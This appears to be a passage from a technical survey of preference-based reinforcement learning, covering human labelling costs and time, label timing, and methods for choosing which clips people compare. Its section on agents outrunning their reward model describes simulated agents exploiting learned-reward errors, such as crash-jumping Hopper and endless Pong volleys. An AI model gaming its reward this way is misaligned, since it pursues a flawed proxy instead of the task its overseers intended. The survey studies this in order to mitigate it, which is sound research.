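The time per preference has not fallen much since 2017, at least for short clips. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) built an interface that lets a person compare two groups of clips at once and turns each answer into several pairwise preferences. They taught Hopper a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or about two seconds per preference. But teaching the cheetah to stand up took 3.5 seconds per preference and teaching a two-legged walker to do the splits took 3.9, about the same as for the contractors who compared one pair at a time. Browsing the clips and choosing the groups took up much of the time that comparing groups might have saved. In a direct test with ten users, however,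 the interface produced 87% more preferences than pairwise comparison in the same time.

People take longer to answer queries about physical robots. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 participants designed signals for a real robot and took an average of 27 seconds per query. At that rate, the 900 answers for Hopper would take almost seven hours. Each participant received a $20 gift card for the study, which included about 18 minutes using the two interfaces.

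Kompatscher and colleagues gave each of their ten users a €30 voucher for about two hours, or roughly €15 an hour. All ten had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year, so the voucher was probably a thank-you payment and not the market rate for their expertise.

Expert judgement costs more mainly because each answer takes longer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read 60 pairs of stories of roughly 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. Annotators' median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. At those speeds, 5,000 comparisons would take 150 to 580 hours and cost €2,250 to €8,700 even at €15 an hour. An expert with a higher hourly rate may still cost less per answer if they work faster. One annotator was fast enough to raise doubts about their attention, but the researchers kept the data because the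 annotator was a professional reader and worked at a steady pace.

Comparing outputs can still be an efficient use of such people's time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators detected deliberate differences in quality faster and more accurately when they compared two outputs than when they scored them against criteria written by experts. But they preferred the higher-quality output only 67% of the time, so a buyer may need several judgements for each comparison.

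### Instruction, waiting and fatigue

The 2017 contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. That adds little to five hours of labelling, but 20 labels take less than two minutes, so in a very small study the preparation can take longer than the labelling. In the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, participants first learned the delivery game by steering the van across a series of practice maps, then labelled 35 to 50 pairs and took a comprehension test. The researchers removed the answers of people who had misunderstood the task or not paid attention, so the time those people spent produced no usable labels. In some experiments, the researchers recruited replacements.

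Kompatscher and colleagues recorded how participants spent a two-hour session. Participants took 30 minutes to learn two interfaces. With each interface, they then completed seven rounds of three minutes of labelling and about two minutes of waiting while the system retrained and produced new clips. A questionnaire and interview took another 20 minutes. Of the two hours, 42 minutes went on labelling, so the €30 voucher works out at about €43 per hour of labelling. An ordinary labelling job would not need the interview or the second interface, but it would still include about two minutes of waiting for every three minutes of labelling.

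The 2017 system avoided much of this waiting by letting the agent and the labeller work independently. Contractors still had to book time slots, because the clips came from an agent in training, and they sometimes waited a minute or more when the server ran out of clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the wait altogether. Their user drives a car for a few minutes in a simulator learned from old recordings, then compares clips of those drives without waiting for the system to retrain and generate more. But the user has to spend time driving, and someone must already have made the recordings.

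Participants in *FARPLS* (2024), a study of robot-trajectory labelling, needed less time per pair as they got used to the task, so a short trial may overestimate the time per pair in a long one. Extra information on the screen, meant to help them notice details, made the work slower overall.

Faster answers can also be a sign of fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. In the later batches, two of them increasingly gave the same label five or more times in a row, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply in those batches. This is what one would expect if people had stopped thinking about each answer, though the texts may also have differed between batches. Repeated clips of a robot falling over could easily have the same effect.

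Few people want to label for five hours at a stretch. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports a survey in which crowd workers on Prolific preferred sessions of less than an hour on average, and those on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Toloka preferred about two hours. The questions were about studies that run over several sessions, not about labelling robot clips, but the answers suggest that one Atari game would need at least three sessions or several people. Each new person needs to be given the instructions and may judge the clips by slightly different standards.

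## Why label what the agent has just done?

The contractors in the 2017 study had to book time slots because their clips came from an agent that was still learning. A learning agent soon starts to behave differently from an untrained one, so a reward model trained only on clips of the untrained agent would not cover the new behaviour. Otherwise, it would have been simpler to record the untrained agent once, label those clips in an afternoon and leave the agent to train alone.

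### How an agent outruns its reward model

Suppose all of Hopper's labels compare one fall with another. People prefer the falls in which the robot keeps its body up for longer, so the reward model learns to reward height. This works well enough for falls, but the agent then learns to earn more reward by jumping into the air and crashing. None of the labelled clips showed a jump like that, so the reward model was not trained to score the crash badly.

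Researchers call this problem distribution shift. The current policy's visitation distribution, meaning how often it reaches each situation, no longer matches that of the clips people labelled. In unfamiliar situations, the reward model scores some behaviour too high and some too low. Training makes the problem worse because it favours whatever scores highest, so the agent drifts towards behaviour that the model overrates. The agent can therefore learn very poor behaviour even when the reward model is fairly accurate on average.

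*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also finds, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, that training harder on an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers performance on the real task. It proposes stopping training early to prevent this.

Fresh labels let the agent keep training, because people see its new behaviour and can correct the scores the model gives it. In the Hopper example, the next pair of clips might show the high jump with its crash and a low hop with a clean landing. If the model's total score for the jump is 3 points higher, it predicts a 0.953 probability that the person will pick the jump. If the person picks the hop instead, training lowers the jump's scores and raises the hop's with a strength of 0.953, close to the maximum of 1. Another comparison between two falls would probably change the scores much less. The agent has already found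 the model's mistake by exploiting it, so the person only needs to see a clip of the result.

### Labelling only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* compared its usual system with a version that collected all its labels at the beginning of training. A scripted labeller gave 700 labels for each robot task and about 5,000 for each Atari game. The results were averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

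The start-only version performed poorly. Its reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised this part sometimes behaved bizarrely. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

This is roughly what one would expect from the clips. A paddle that moves at random misses most balls, so early clips show many points lost and hardly any points won. The reward model can learn that missing is bad, but it has little chance to learn that scoring is good.

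The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just once beforehand. The experiment supports a slightly narrower conclusion, because the labels collected only at the start covered about the least useful behaviour available. Labels on a varied set of old recordings that included some good play might have worked much better.

### Spreading the labels out

The falling labelling rate of the usual 2017 system followed a simple formula. After $T$ steps, the planned rate was

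$$\text{rate}(T) = \text{rate}(0) \cdot \frac{c}{T + c}$$

where $c$ was 2 million for the robots and 5 million for the Atari games. An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of random play, and the other 5,000 followed over 50 million steps. By the end, the rate had dropped to one eleventh of its initial level. Adding up the rate over time puts about half of those 5,000 labels in the first 12 million steps and only about 400 in the last 10 million.

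The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would have enough influence. By the end of a 5,500-label run, it no longer used the oldest 2,500. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a similar schedule, with 500 labels at the start and 6,300 during training, but its reward model kept training on all of them. Discarding old labels lets the model adapt faster, but it may also lose what it learned from them about why some early behaviour was bad.

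Some evidence suggests that the timing of labels matters even when their number stays the same. In *DUO*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave several preference methods 1,000 scripted labels each to teach a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When they spread the same number of labels over a longer part of training, all the existing methods improved.

### Query-policy misalignment

Labels collected throughout training can still go to outdated behaviour. On-policy methods avoid this, but off-policy methods such as PEBBLE may choose clips from old runs in their buffer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this wastes many labels. They use the term "query-policy misalignment" for asking people about behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce.

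The first experiment is a small navigation task in which an agent crosses a flat square from (1, 1) to (10, 10). The agent can move up to one unit along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. The hidden reward is the negative of the distance to the goal. The agent gets eight labels, each comparing two five-step clips.

Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE on this task with three ways of choosing clips: at random, by how much the predictions of several reward models disagreed, or from the agent's latest behaviour. The first query was always random. After that, the random and disagreement methods usually chose clips from places where the current policy no longer went. The agent learned much better with labels on its latest behaviour. The reward learned from those labels didn't match the true one, but it penalised detours more strictly, which may have made it more useful for finding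 the goal.

Eight labels on a toy task are weak evidence, so Hu and colleagues also checked three walking and running tasks. They calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in each queried clip. For PEBBLE's clips, the likelihood was low. When they changed PEBBLE to select clips of recent behaviour, the likelihood rose and the agents performed considerably better. This is the cleanest evidence in the study for labelling recent behaviour, because nothing else about the method changed.

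### Ten recent runs

The full method, QPA, keeps the agent's most recent runs in a separate small buffer and draws clips from it at random. On most tasks the buffer holds ten runs. In the walking and running tasks, where a run lasts 1,000 steps, this covers the last 10,000 steps. PEBBLE's buffer for choosing clips held 100 runs in the same experiments. Recording new runs just for labelling would give even fresher clips, but the agent would have to take extra steps in the environment.

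QPA also changes which experience the agent learns from. An off-policy agent learns to estimate how much reward will follow each action, usually from experience sampled evenly across its whole replay buffer. Much of that experience is old, and the new labels provide little information about it. QPA therefore draws half of the experience from the ten most recent runs and half from the whole buffer. Performance dropped when Hu and colleagues removed the recent half, but drawing 80% from recent runs worked about as well as drawing 50%.

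An error bound gives the intuition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error per step over the situations and actions that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average error that the agent adds when it estimates future reward from the model's scores. Finally, let $\gamma$ be the discount, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then

$$\text{average error in estimated future reward} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

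The first term adds up the model's errors over time: $\varepsilon$ now, $\gamma\varepsilon$ one step later, $\gamma^2\varepsilon$ the step after that, and so on. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes the sum $100\varepsilon$, so an average error of 0.01 per step can grow into an error of 1 in the estimated total. Errors in places the policy never visits don't appear in the bound, so labels there don't tighten it.

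Hu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and it has gaps. The proof assumes that situations one step later have the same distribution as the current ones, which isn't true in general. The bound also covers only how well the agent can judge its current policy. To improve, the agent has to judge actions that this policy rarely takes, and the reward model may be wrong about those.

### Nine simulated tasks

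Hu and colleagues then compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a method that adds machine-made labels. They used six tasks in which a simulated body walks or stands and three with a robot arm. They ran each method five times per task, with a scripted labeller answering the queries. The table gives the average final scores, which are success rates for the arm tasks.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on true reward |
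|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Arm, unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
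| Arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| Arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods on every task. On the walker's walking task, it scored 672 with 60 labels, while PEBBLE scored 571 with 150. At three to five seconds per label, a person would spend three to five minutes labelling for QPA and about eight to twelve for PEBBLE. On the four-legged robot's running task, QPA did about as well with 600 labels as PEBBLE did with 1,000.

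The robot-arm results are much less convincing, because QPA's lead over PEBBLE was 5 to 7 percentage points while success rates typically varied by about 40 points. Labelling recent behaviour also didn't make up for having far too few labels. With 5,000 labels, the standing humanoid scored 79 with QPA and 28 with PEBBLE, compared with 503 with the true reward.

Recent clips also account for only part of these gains. QPA changes the replay too, and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs for training the reward model. When Hu and colleagues added these components to PEBBLE one at a time, asking about recent clips helped, but the full result required combining this with the new replay. Cutting up the clips helped on most but not all tasks.

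They also tested whether some queries should cover older behaviour. Two variants of QPA drew 20% or 50% of the queried clips from the whole replay buffer. Both performed worse on the walking and running tasks than QPA did with only recent clips.

QPA's progress on the four-legged tasks depended on continued labelling. QPA was ahead of the agent trained on the true reward at first but stalled after the labels stopped. When Hu and colleagues gave more labels and kept labelling throughout training, QPA often learned faster than the true-reward agent, and it ended with a higher score on the four-legged running task. They suggest that the learned reward gives the current policy more useful guidance about what leads to success later.

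### Do the gains hold up elsewhere?

Feng and colleagues support the general idea but define freshness differently. An old run can still be relevant if the current policy would act in the same way. For each run in the buffer, their method DUO adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the recorded actions:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \ln \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

DUO takes clips only from runs with an above-average total, and it favours runs further above the average. It then chooses clips for which the reward model's predictions are uncertain and filters out repetitive pairs. With a scripted labeller and five runs per task, DUO beat QPA on most of the seven tasks. It fell slightly behind on the running cheetah, and all methods finished about equal on one of the arm tasks. DUO performed worse without its preference for current behaviour.

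Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, got a less favourable result when they reran QPA on six robot-arm tasks with a scripted labeller. After a million steps, QPA and PEBBLE both succeeded 53% of the time on average. QPA was far better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but far worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). It was also worse at unlocking a door (28% against 52%), although Hu and colleagues had found it slightly better at that task.

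Ni and colleagues used 1,000 labels for the door lock task instead of 2,000. They were also testing QPA as a rival to their own method, which they tuned for the tasks, and chance could explain some of the differences. When they made 10% of the labels wrong on two tasks, both QPA and their own way of choosing clips did much worse, so real people's mistakes could lower these success rates further.

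They also transferred the policy from each method's best simulation run to a physical arm and tested it 20 times per task. Over four tasks, QPA averaged a 49% success rate and PEBBLE 34%. But QPA was worse at opening a door, and much of its lead came from closing one. The benefit of recent clips therefore looks fairly well supported for walking and running but doubtful for arms.

Tests with real people are very small. In Hu and colleagues' study, two people gave 100 labels for the running cheetah, and QPA clearly beat PEBBLE. They could skip pairs that were hard to compare, and these didn't count towards the 100, so they may have watched more clips than 100 labels required. In Feng and colleagues' study, one person who already knew the task gave DUO and PEBBLE 150 labels each, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. DUO's agent succeeded in all ten evaluations,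 while PEBBLE's hardly stood up. However, DUO also chose uncertain and varied clips, so labelling recent behaviour can't explain the whole difference.

### The case against recent clips

Ten runs of nearly the same policy can look so similar that a person has little to say when comparing two of them. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 runs. On the four-legged running task, 50 runs brought no improvement, presumably because many were out of date. But five weren't always better than ten, and they suspected that the clips had become too alike. For the robot arm, they used 30 or 60 runs. Researchers with a scripted labeller can try several buffer sizes, but a team paying people for each run would have to guess which size to use.

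The problem may be worse for robot arms. If the gripper hasn't reached the window handle yet, most recent clips show it waving nearby or hardly moving. Ni and colleagues' method instead searches the whole buffer for pairs of clips with plenty of movement in clearly different directions. It succeeded 86% of the time when built on PEBBLE, compared with 53% for QPA on the same tasks. But it also rewards the agent for exploring, which probably explains part of the gain.

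Recent clips may also never show good behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents learning only from preferences made no progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two Atari games in which random exploration rarely finds anything worth rewarding. More labels didn't help on *Hero*, a third such game. A program provided these labels, but people would face the same difficulty, because they can't pick a clip of good play if there isn't one.

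Hu and colleagues reply that searching the whole buffer finds high-reward behaviour only by chance. They think the agent should do the exploring, and people should help it with what it is doing now. QPA's agent already gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and removing the bonus hurt its performance.

This is a good argument against labelling old clips at random. In a buffer of the agent's own runs, the older ones are mostly worse, and if the agent has never entered a room in *Montezuma's Revenge*, no old clip will show that room. But the older clips in the 20% and 50% tests weren't chosen for good behaviour, so the tests don't rule out a method that finds the best old runs and asks people about those. This could help if the agent gets worse during training, since its best behaviour might then be a hundred runs old.

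The current policy may also not be the right target. Kaufmann and colleagues call queries wasteful when they improve the reward in regions that the current policy may never visit, but training should eventually change which regions the agent visits. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for fixed datasets, chooses the queries that reveal most about the best policy. Labelling recent behaviour is perhaps an easy substitute for choosing queries this way, and a better one the closer the agent is to good performance.

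### A reward that works for only one agent

Labels on a narrow range of behaviour can also produce a reward model that is hard to reuse. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model alongside a simulated cheetah, using labels from a program, then froze the reward model and used it to train new cheetahs from scratch. They varied how long the first cheetah trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they trained ten reward models and tested each on five new cheetahs.

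With more training between rounds, the first cheetah ran better but the new ones ran worse. In the longest training runs, most labelled clips showed good running and few showed the stages between flailing and running. McKinney and colleagues think this made the reward model a poor guide for a beginner. The first cheetah was unaffected because it had already passed that stage.

A second experiment used two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent usually stayed there, so there were few labels on the outer room. A single reward network sometimes gave parts of the outer room very high scores by mistake, and new agents could end up going to those parts instead. Averaging the scores of five networks solved the problem, because their mistakes tended to cancel out. Longer training between rounds didn't clearly make reuse harder in these small tasks,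 so the cheetah result may not be general.

McKinney and colleagues chose clips at random from all the runs they had collected, so they didn't compare recent clips with old ones. Restricting queries to the last ten runs would presumably narrow the range of labelled behaviour further. That doesn't matter if the team needs only the trained robot, but if it later wants to train a larger network or a robot with different joints, it may have to pay for many of the labels again.

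### Someone has to be there

The practical drawback of fresh labels is that someone must answer while training runs. In Hu and colleagues' walker experiments, the agent asked for ten labels every 20,000 steps, ten times in all. At three to five seconds per answer, each session would take a person less than a minute. But a physical robot that acts 20 times per second would need about 17 minutes for 20,000 steps, so the person would have to be available for nearly three hours to do five to eight minutes of labelling.

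PEBBLE also collects labels during training, so needing fewer labels than PEBBLE saves the labeller time. Compared with labelling old recordings in one sitting, however, the labeller could easily lose that time waiting for the next question, unless they have other work to do or look after several robots. Experiments with scripted labellers don't show this waiting time, because a program is always available and responds immediately.

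The system also has to choose clips quickly, because, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, it may not be practical to keep a live labeller waiting while it works out what to ask. Drawing clips at random from the latest runs takes almost no computing and may not reduce performance much. In *LEMUR* (2026), random selection achieved most of the performance of a method that searched a pool ten times as large for the most uncertain pairs.

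The 2017 system kept the agent training while people answered, so its labels were always slightly out of date. Pausing the agent would keep them current but leave the robot idle. Another compromise is to collect pairs in batches so that several people can answer at the same time, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) do in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Language-model developers face a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the two main challenges as the cost of collecting preferences and the need to collect them on the current model's output.

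A small delay may do little harm. Feng and colleagues doubled the maximum batch from 100 to 200 queries on the four-legged walking task, and from 50 to 100 on a task where an arm sweeps an object into a hole. On both tasks, final performance was similar to that with the smaller batches, although DUO's filter removes repetitive pairs, so the number of questions may not have doubled. With batches of 200, a person would work for 10 to 17 minutes at a time and could then leave until the next batch was ready.

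## Which pairs of clips are worth a person's attention?

Ten recent runs of 1,000 steps, cut into 50-step clips, give 200 clips and nearly 20,000 possible pairs. A person might label ten of those pairs before the agent's behaviour changes. The system can pick the ten at random, or it can score every pair by how much the reward model is likely to learn from its label and ask about the highest-scoring ones. In experiments with scripted labellers, scoring has worked modestly better than random choice. The highest-scoring pairs often look nearly the same, which makes them harder for a person to judge than for a program.

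### Scoring a question

Most scores need several reward models instead of one. The models learn from the same answers but start from different random settings, so they tend to agree about behaviour that the answers cover and to differ elsewhere. Suppose there are $M$ models, and model $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the person will pick the first clip. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these probabilities. The entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures how uncertain an answer is, from 0 bits for a certainty to 1 bit for a coin toss. The three usual scores are

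$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar p)^2$$

$$\text{entropy} = h(\bar p)$$

$$\text{information gain} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m)$$

Here is how they rate three pairs of Hopper clips when there are three reward models.

| Pair | Predictions for the first clip | Disagreement | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two almost identical hops | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
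| High jump with a crash, low hop with a clean landing | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Clean hop, fall | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two pairs have equal entropy, but all three models give even odds on the first, so no answer will show which of them is right. Disagreement and information gain are both highest for the second pair, where the models' predictions differ and an answer will be evidence against at least one of them.

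Disagreement and information gain can still rank pairs differently. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 for one pair, and 0.59 and 0.99 for another. The disagreement, measured as variance, is 0.04 for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.12 bits for the first and 0.21 for the second. One model gives a probability of 0.99 for the second pair, so the opposite answer would nearly rule that model out.

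None of the three scores can detect a mistake that all the models share. If every model has learned to reward height, they will all predict with high confidence that a person would prefer the high jump, and that pair will score as low as the clean hop paired with the fall. Labelling recent behaviour can still reveal this mistake.

### Choosing a whole batch

A system that takes the ten highest-scoring pairs may end up asking ten versions of one question. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this with a method from the design of experiments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as distance and height, and that only the weights are unknown. Let $x$ be the difference between the two runs' feature totals in a pair. The method looks for the set of pairs that makes the determinant of

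$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} x x^\top$$

as large as possible, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ a constant. A larger determinant means a smaller range of weights that could explain the answers.

Suppose $V$ starts as the identity matrix, so its determinant is 1. The clips in pair A differ only in distance, by 3, and those in pair B differ only in height, by 2. Asking about A would raise the determinant to 10 and asking about B would raise it to 5, so the method selects A first. Asking about A again would then raise it to 19, while asking about B would raise it to 50, so the method selects B next. Choosing pairs one at a time in this way achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. The calculation doesn't use the answers, so the system can plan a whole batch before anyone labels a pair.

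The guarantee bounds regret, the total reward the agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. After $T$ rounds, regret is with high probability at most proportional to $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$, leaving out logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the bound on average loss per round, and doubling the number of features $d$ makes the bound on regret 2.8 times as large. The factor $\kappa$ is 22 if the total rewards of two runs can differ by up to 3, and about 22,000 if they can differ by up to 10. It grows because people's answers about very unequal runs are so predictable that they reveal little about the exact weights.

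The proof also assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that a reinforcement-learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it receives. Neither assumption is certain to hold for real people and robots. The guarantee also doesn't mean fewer labels, since in the worst case any method with regret this low needs a number of labels proportional to $T$. The evidence that the method can use fewer labels comes from a simulated cart that balances a pole, where a program gave the answers. Over ten runs, the designed batches led to the best performance with far fewer queries than the other versions of the algorithm. Those versions asked about every pair they collected, so the test doesn't show whether a random subset of the same size would have done as well.

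### Do the scores beat random choice?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) selected pairs by how much its reward networks disagreed about them. The paper described this method as a crude approximation, and random selection gave better results on some tasks. But Ni and colleagues cite later results for PEBBLE as evidence that selecting by disagreement and entropy helps on complex tasks.

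*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. Zhou and Biyik made a pool of 150,000 pairs from recorded behaviour for each of 12 simulated tasks, including running, pen twirling and maze navigation. A program answered 60 queries per run, roughly 5 to 15% of them incorrectly. They tested five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, each with 12 random starts, and measured how well the model predicted answers to new pairs throughout each run.

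Choosing pairs by information gain rather than at random helped three of the five methods of modelling uncertainty. It raised the normalised score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, and by 0.03 and 0.04 for two other methods. It showed no benefit for dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. The paper's own method gained only 0.01, which could be chance. When both used information gain, that method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, so with random pairs it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble using information gain. In this test, improving the model of uncertainty raised the score more than changing how pairs were chosen.

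The simpler scores, disagreement and entropy, did worse. Neither of the two best methods beat its own random version with either score, and on two tasks disagreement made Zhou and Biyik's method much worse. Better predictions also didn't clearly lead to better behaviour, since policies trained on the rewards learned with information gain performed similarly across all five methods.

Zhou and Biyik then repeated the reward-learning test with labels from crowd workers. No method predicted the workers' labels well, and none did better with selected pairs than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single labeller can't represent. Alternatively, the selected pairs may have been the ones that people labelled least reliably.

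### Clips too alike to judge

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) explains why choosing pairs by the reward models' disagreement leads to hard questions. Suppose each model estimates a clip's total reward with a random error of the same typical size. If one clip is far better than the other, the errors rarely change which clip comes out ahead, so the models agree. If the clips are about equally good, small errors push the predictions to either side of 0.5. With a typical error of 1, the paper's approximation gives a disagreement of about 0.063 for two equal clips, 0.055 for clips whose totals differ by 1, and 0.022 for clips whose totals differ by 3. Real models make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, so choosing by disagreement will also pick out some pairs that are new and easy to judge.

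Mu and colleagues tested how well people judge pairs of clips with similar rewards by labelling 1.5-second clips themselves, 60 pairs for each size of difference in reward. Their answers matched the ground-truth reward less often as the difference got smaller. They knew the tasks well, so outside labellers would probably make more mistakes.

A mistake about two nearly equal clips can harm the reward model. If the model predicts 0.5, either answer pushes the scores of the two clips apart with a strength of 0.5, and a wrong answer pushes them in the wrong direction. A tie would be more accurate, if the interface allows one and the person is willing to use it.

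A pair can also be easy to judge but teach the agent little. For example, the reward models may disagree about two kinds of fall even though the agent no longer falls in either way. Ni and colleagues describe a similar problem, where a clip of a robot arm that hardly moves may score high on uncertainty but contribute little to learning the task, and people may also label it wrongly.

### Making the clips differ

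Mu and colleagues deal with this before labelling starts. Their agent first practises for 500,000 to a million steps without any reward for the task, learning a range of skills that lead to visibly different behaviour. The system then estimates how well each skill performs and scores a pair of clips by

$$(1 + \text{difference between the skills' estimated rewards}) \times (1 + \text{disagreement})$$

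with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair with the maximum disagreement and no difference scores 2, while a pair with 0.5 on both counts scores 2.25. The system therefore accepts a less uncertain question if the person is more likely to see the difference.

The test used a scripted labeller that answered at random when the two runs' totals differed by less than 30% of the recent average. When pairs were chosen by disagreement alone, the labeller could tell the clips apart in 33% of pairs for a running cheetah and 24% for a running walker. The new score raised these figures to 48% and 46%. For a four-legged robot, the figure rose only from 36% to 38% when walking and from 25% to 29% when running. On every task, more than half of the pairs were still too close for this labeller to tell apart. In a small test with 20 human labels per run, the answers matched the ground truth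 more often with the new score than with three other methods.

SENIOR, a method by Ni and colleagues, uses a simpler check that needs no estimate of reward. It draws random pairs of clips from the replay buffer and keeps those in which the gripper's positions are spread out, which removes clips of an arm hovering in one place. It then finds the main axis of movement in each clip and prefers pairs whose axes point in different directions. However, an axis can point either way along the same line, so two similar movements can look like opposite ones unless the software sets its direction consistently.

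SENIOR's high success rates on robot-arm tasks came from experiments with a scripted labeller that always picked the clip with the higher reward. Such a labeller is equally accurate on every pair, so the results can't show that the clips were easier for people to compare. At most, they suggest that the reward model learns more from clips with more movement.

*UBP2* describes a way to produce informative clips as well as select them. The agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, imagines many possible action sequences and looks for one that maximises

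$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

Here $\mu^r$ is the predicted reward and $\mu^q$ the predicted value after the last imagined step $H$. Each $\sigma$ is the uncertainty about the reward ($r$), the effects of actions ($d$) or the later value ($q$), and the weights $\lambda$ set how much each one counts. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. It therefore seeks behaviour that looks promising but uncertain. The system ranks pairs from the whole buffer for labelling in much the same way. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and uses its learned policy.

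On simulated robot-arm tasks with scripted labels, this agent learned with less experience on average than the methods it was compared with. It favours clips with high predicted reward, so it avoids using labels to compare two kinds of fall. But its score doesn't account for whether a person could tell the clips apart, so a pair of excellent, nearly identical attempts could rank near the top.

### CRED: changing the scene

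CRED, a method by Tung and colleagues, generates both runs for each question. It keeps a set of possible reward weights that fit the person's answers so far, picks several very different ones and works out the best run for each. It then shows the person the pair of runs with the highest information gain. For example, the person might compare a run that suits someone who cares only about speed with one that suits someone who wants the robot to stay off asphalt.

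If every route in the scene is paved, no pair of runs will show how the person feels about asphalt. CRED therefore also changes the scene, for instance by giving a street a different surface or moving objects on a table. It tries several scenes, predicts which others might lead to more informative questions, and keeps the best. This takes a lot of computing and requires a simulator that can show scenes the robot has never been in.

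With ten simulated users, CRED's estimated rewards correlated with the true rewards at 0.998 in a moon-landing game, 0.979 on the table task and 0.906 on the delivery task. A rival method based on the 2017 approach showed runs of a policy trained on the current best guess at the reward, with some random variation. Its correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it stopped producing informative questions after about eight answers. The policy kept showing much the same behaviour in the same scene, which is an extreme version of the problem with recent clips.

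In the user study, the 25 participants answered six queries per task with each of three methods, in random order. The queries showed pictures of the scene with the robot's path drawn as arrows. Tung and colleagues told participants to prefer paths that avoided electronics in the table task and routes that avoided asphalt in the delivery task, where participants knew that crossing grass might use energy. These instructions provided a true reward to compare with the learned one. The table shows median results for CRED, for runs of the best-guess policy, and for random runs in random scenes. For the random runs, the system selected pairs by information gain.

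| Measure | CRED | Best-guess policy | Random runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with random runs on the table task. It beat random runs on the delivery task even though they had been competitive with it in simulation. Random runs didn't have to reach the destination, so they were more varied and therefore more informative when a program did the labelling, but people found them harder to interpret. Experiments with scripted labellers can thus favour questions that work poorly with people.

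### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* starts with a robot that has learned about some features of a task well from demonstrations and others poorly. For example, someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from the laptop but forget about the person standing nearby. The system keeps what it learned about well-taught features, treats the weights of poorly taught ones as unknown, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. The researchers call this an informed prior. Choosing pairs by information gain then automatically favours those that differ in the poorly taught features, because most of the uncertainty is there.

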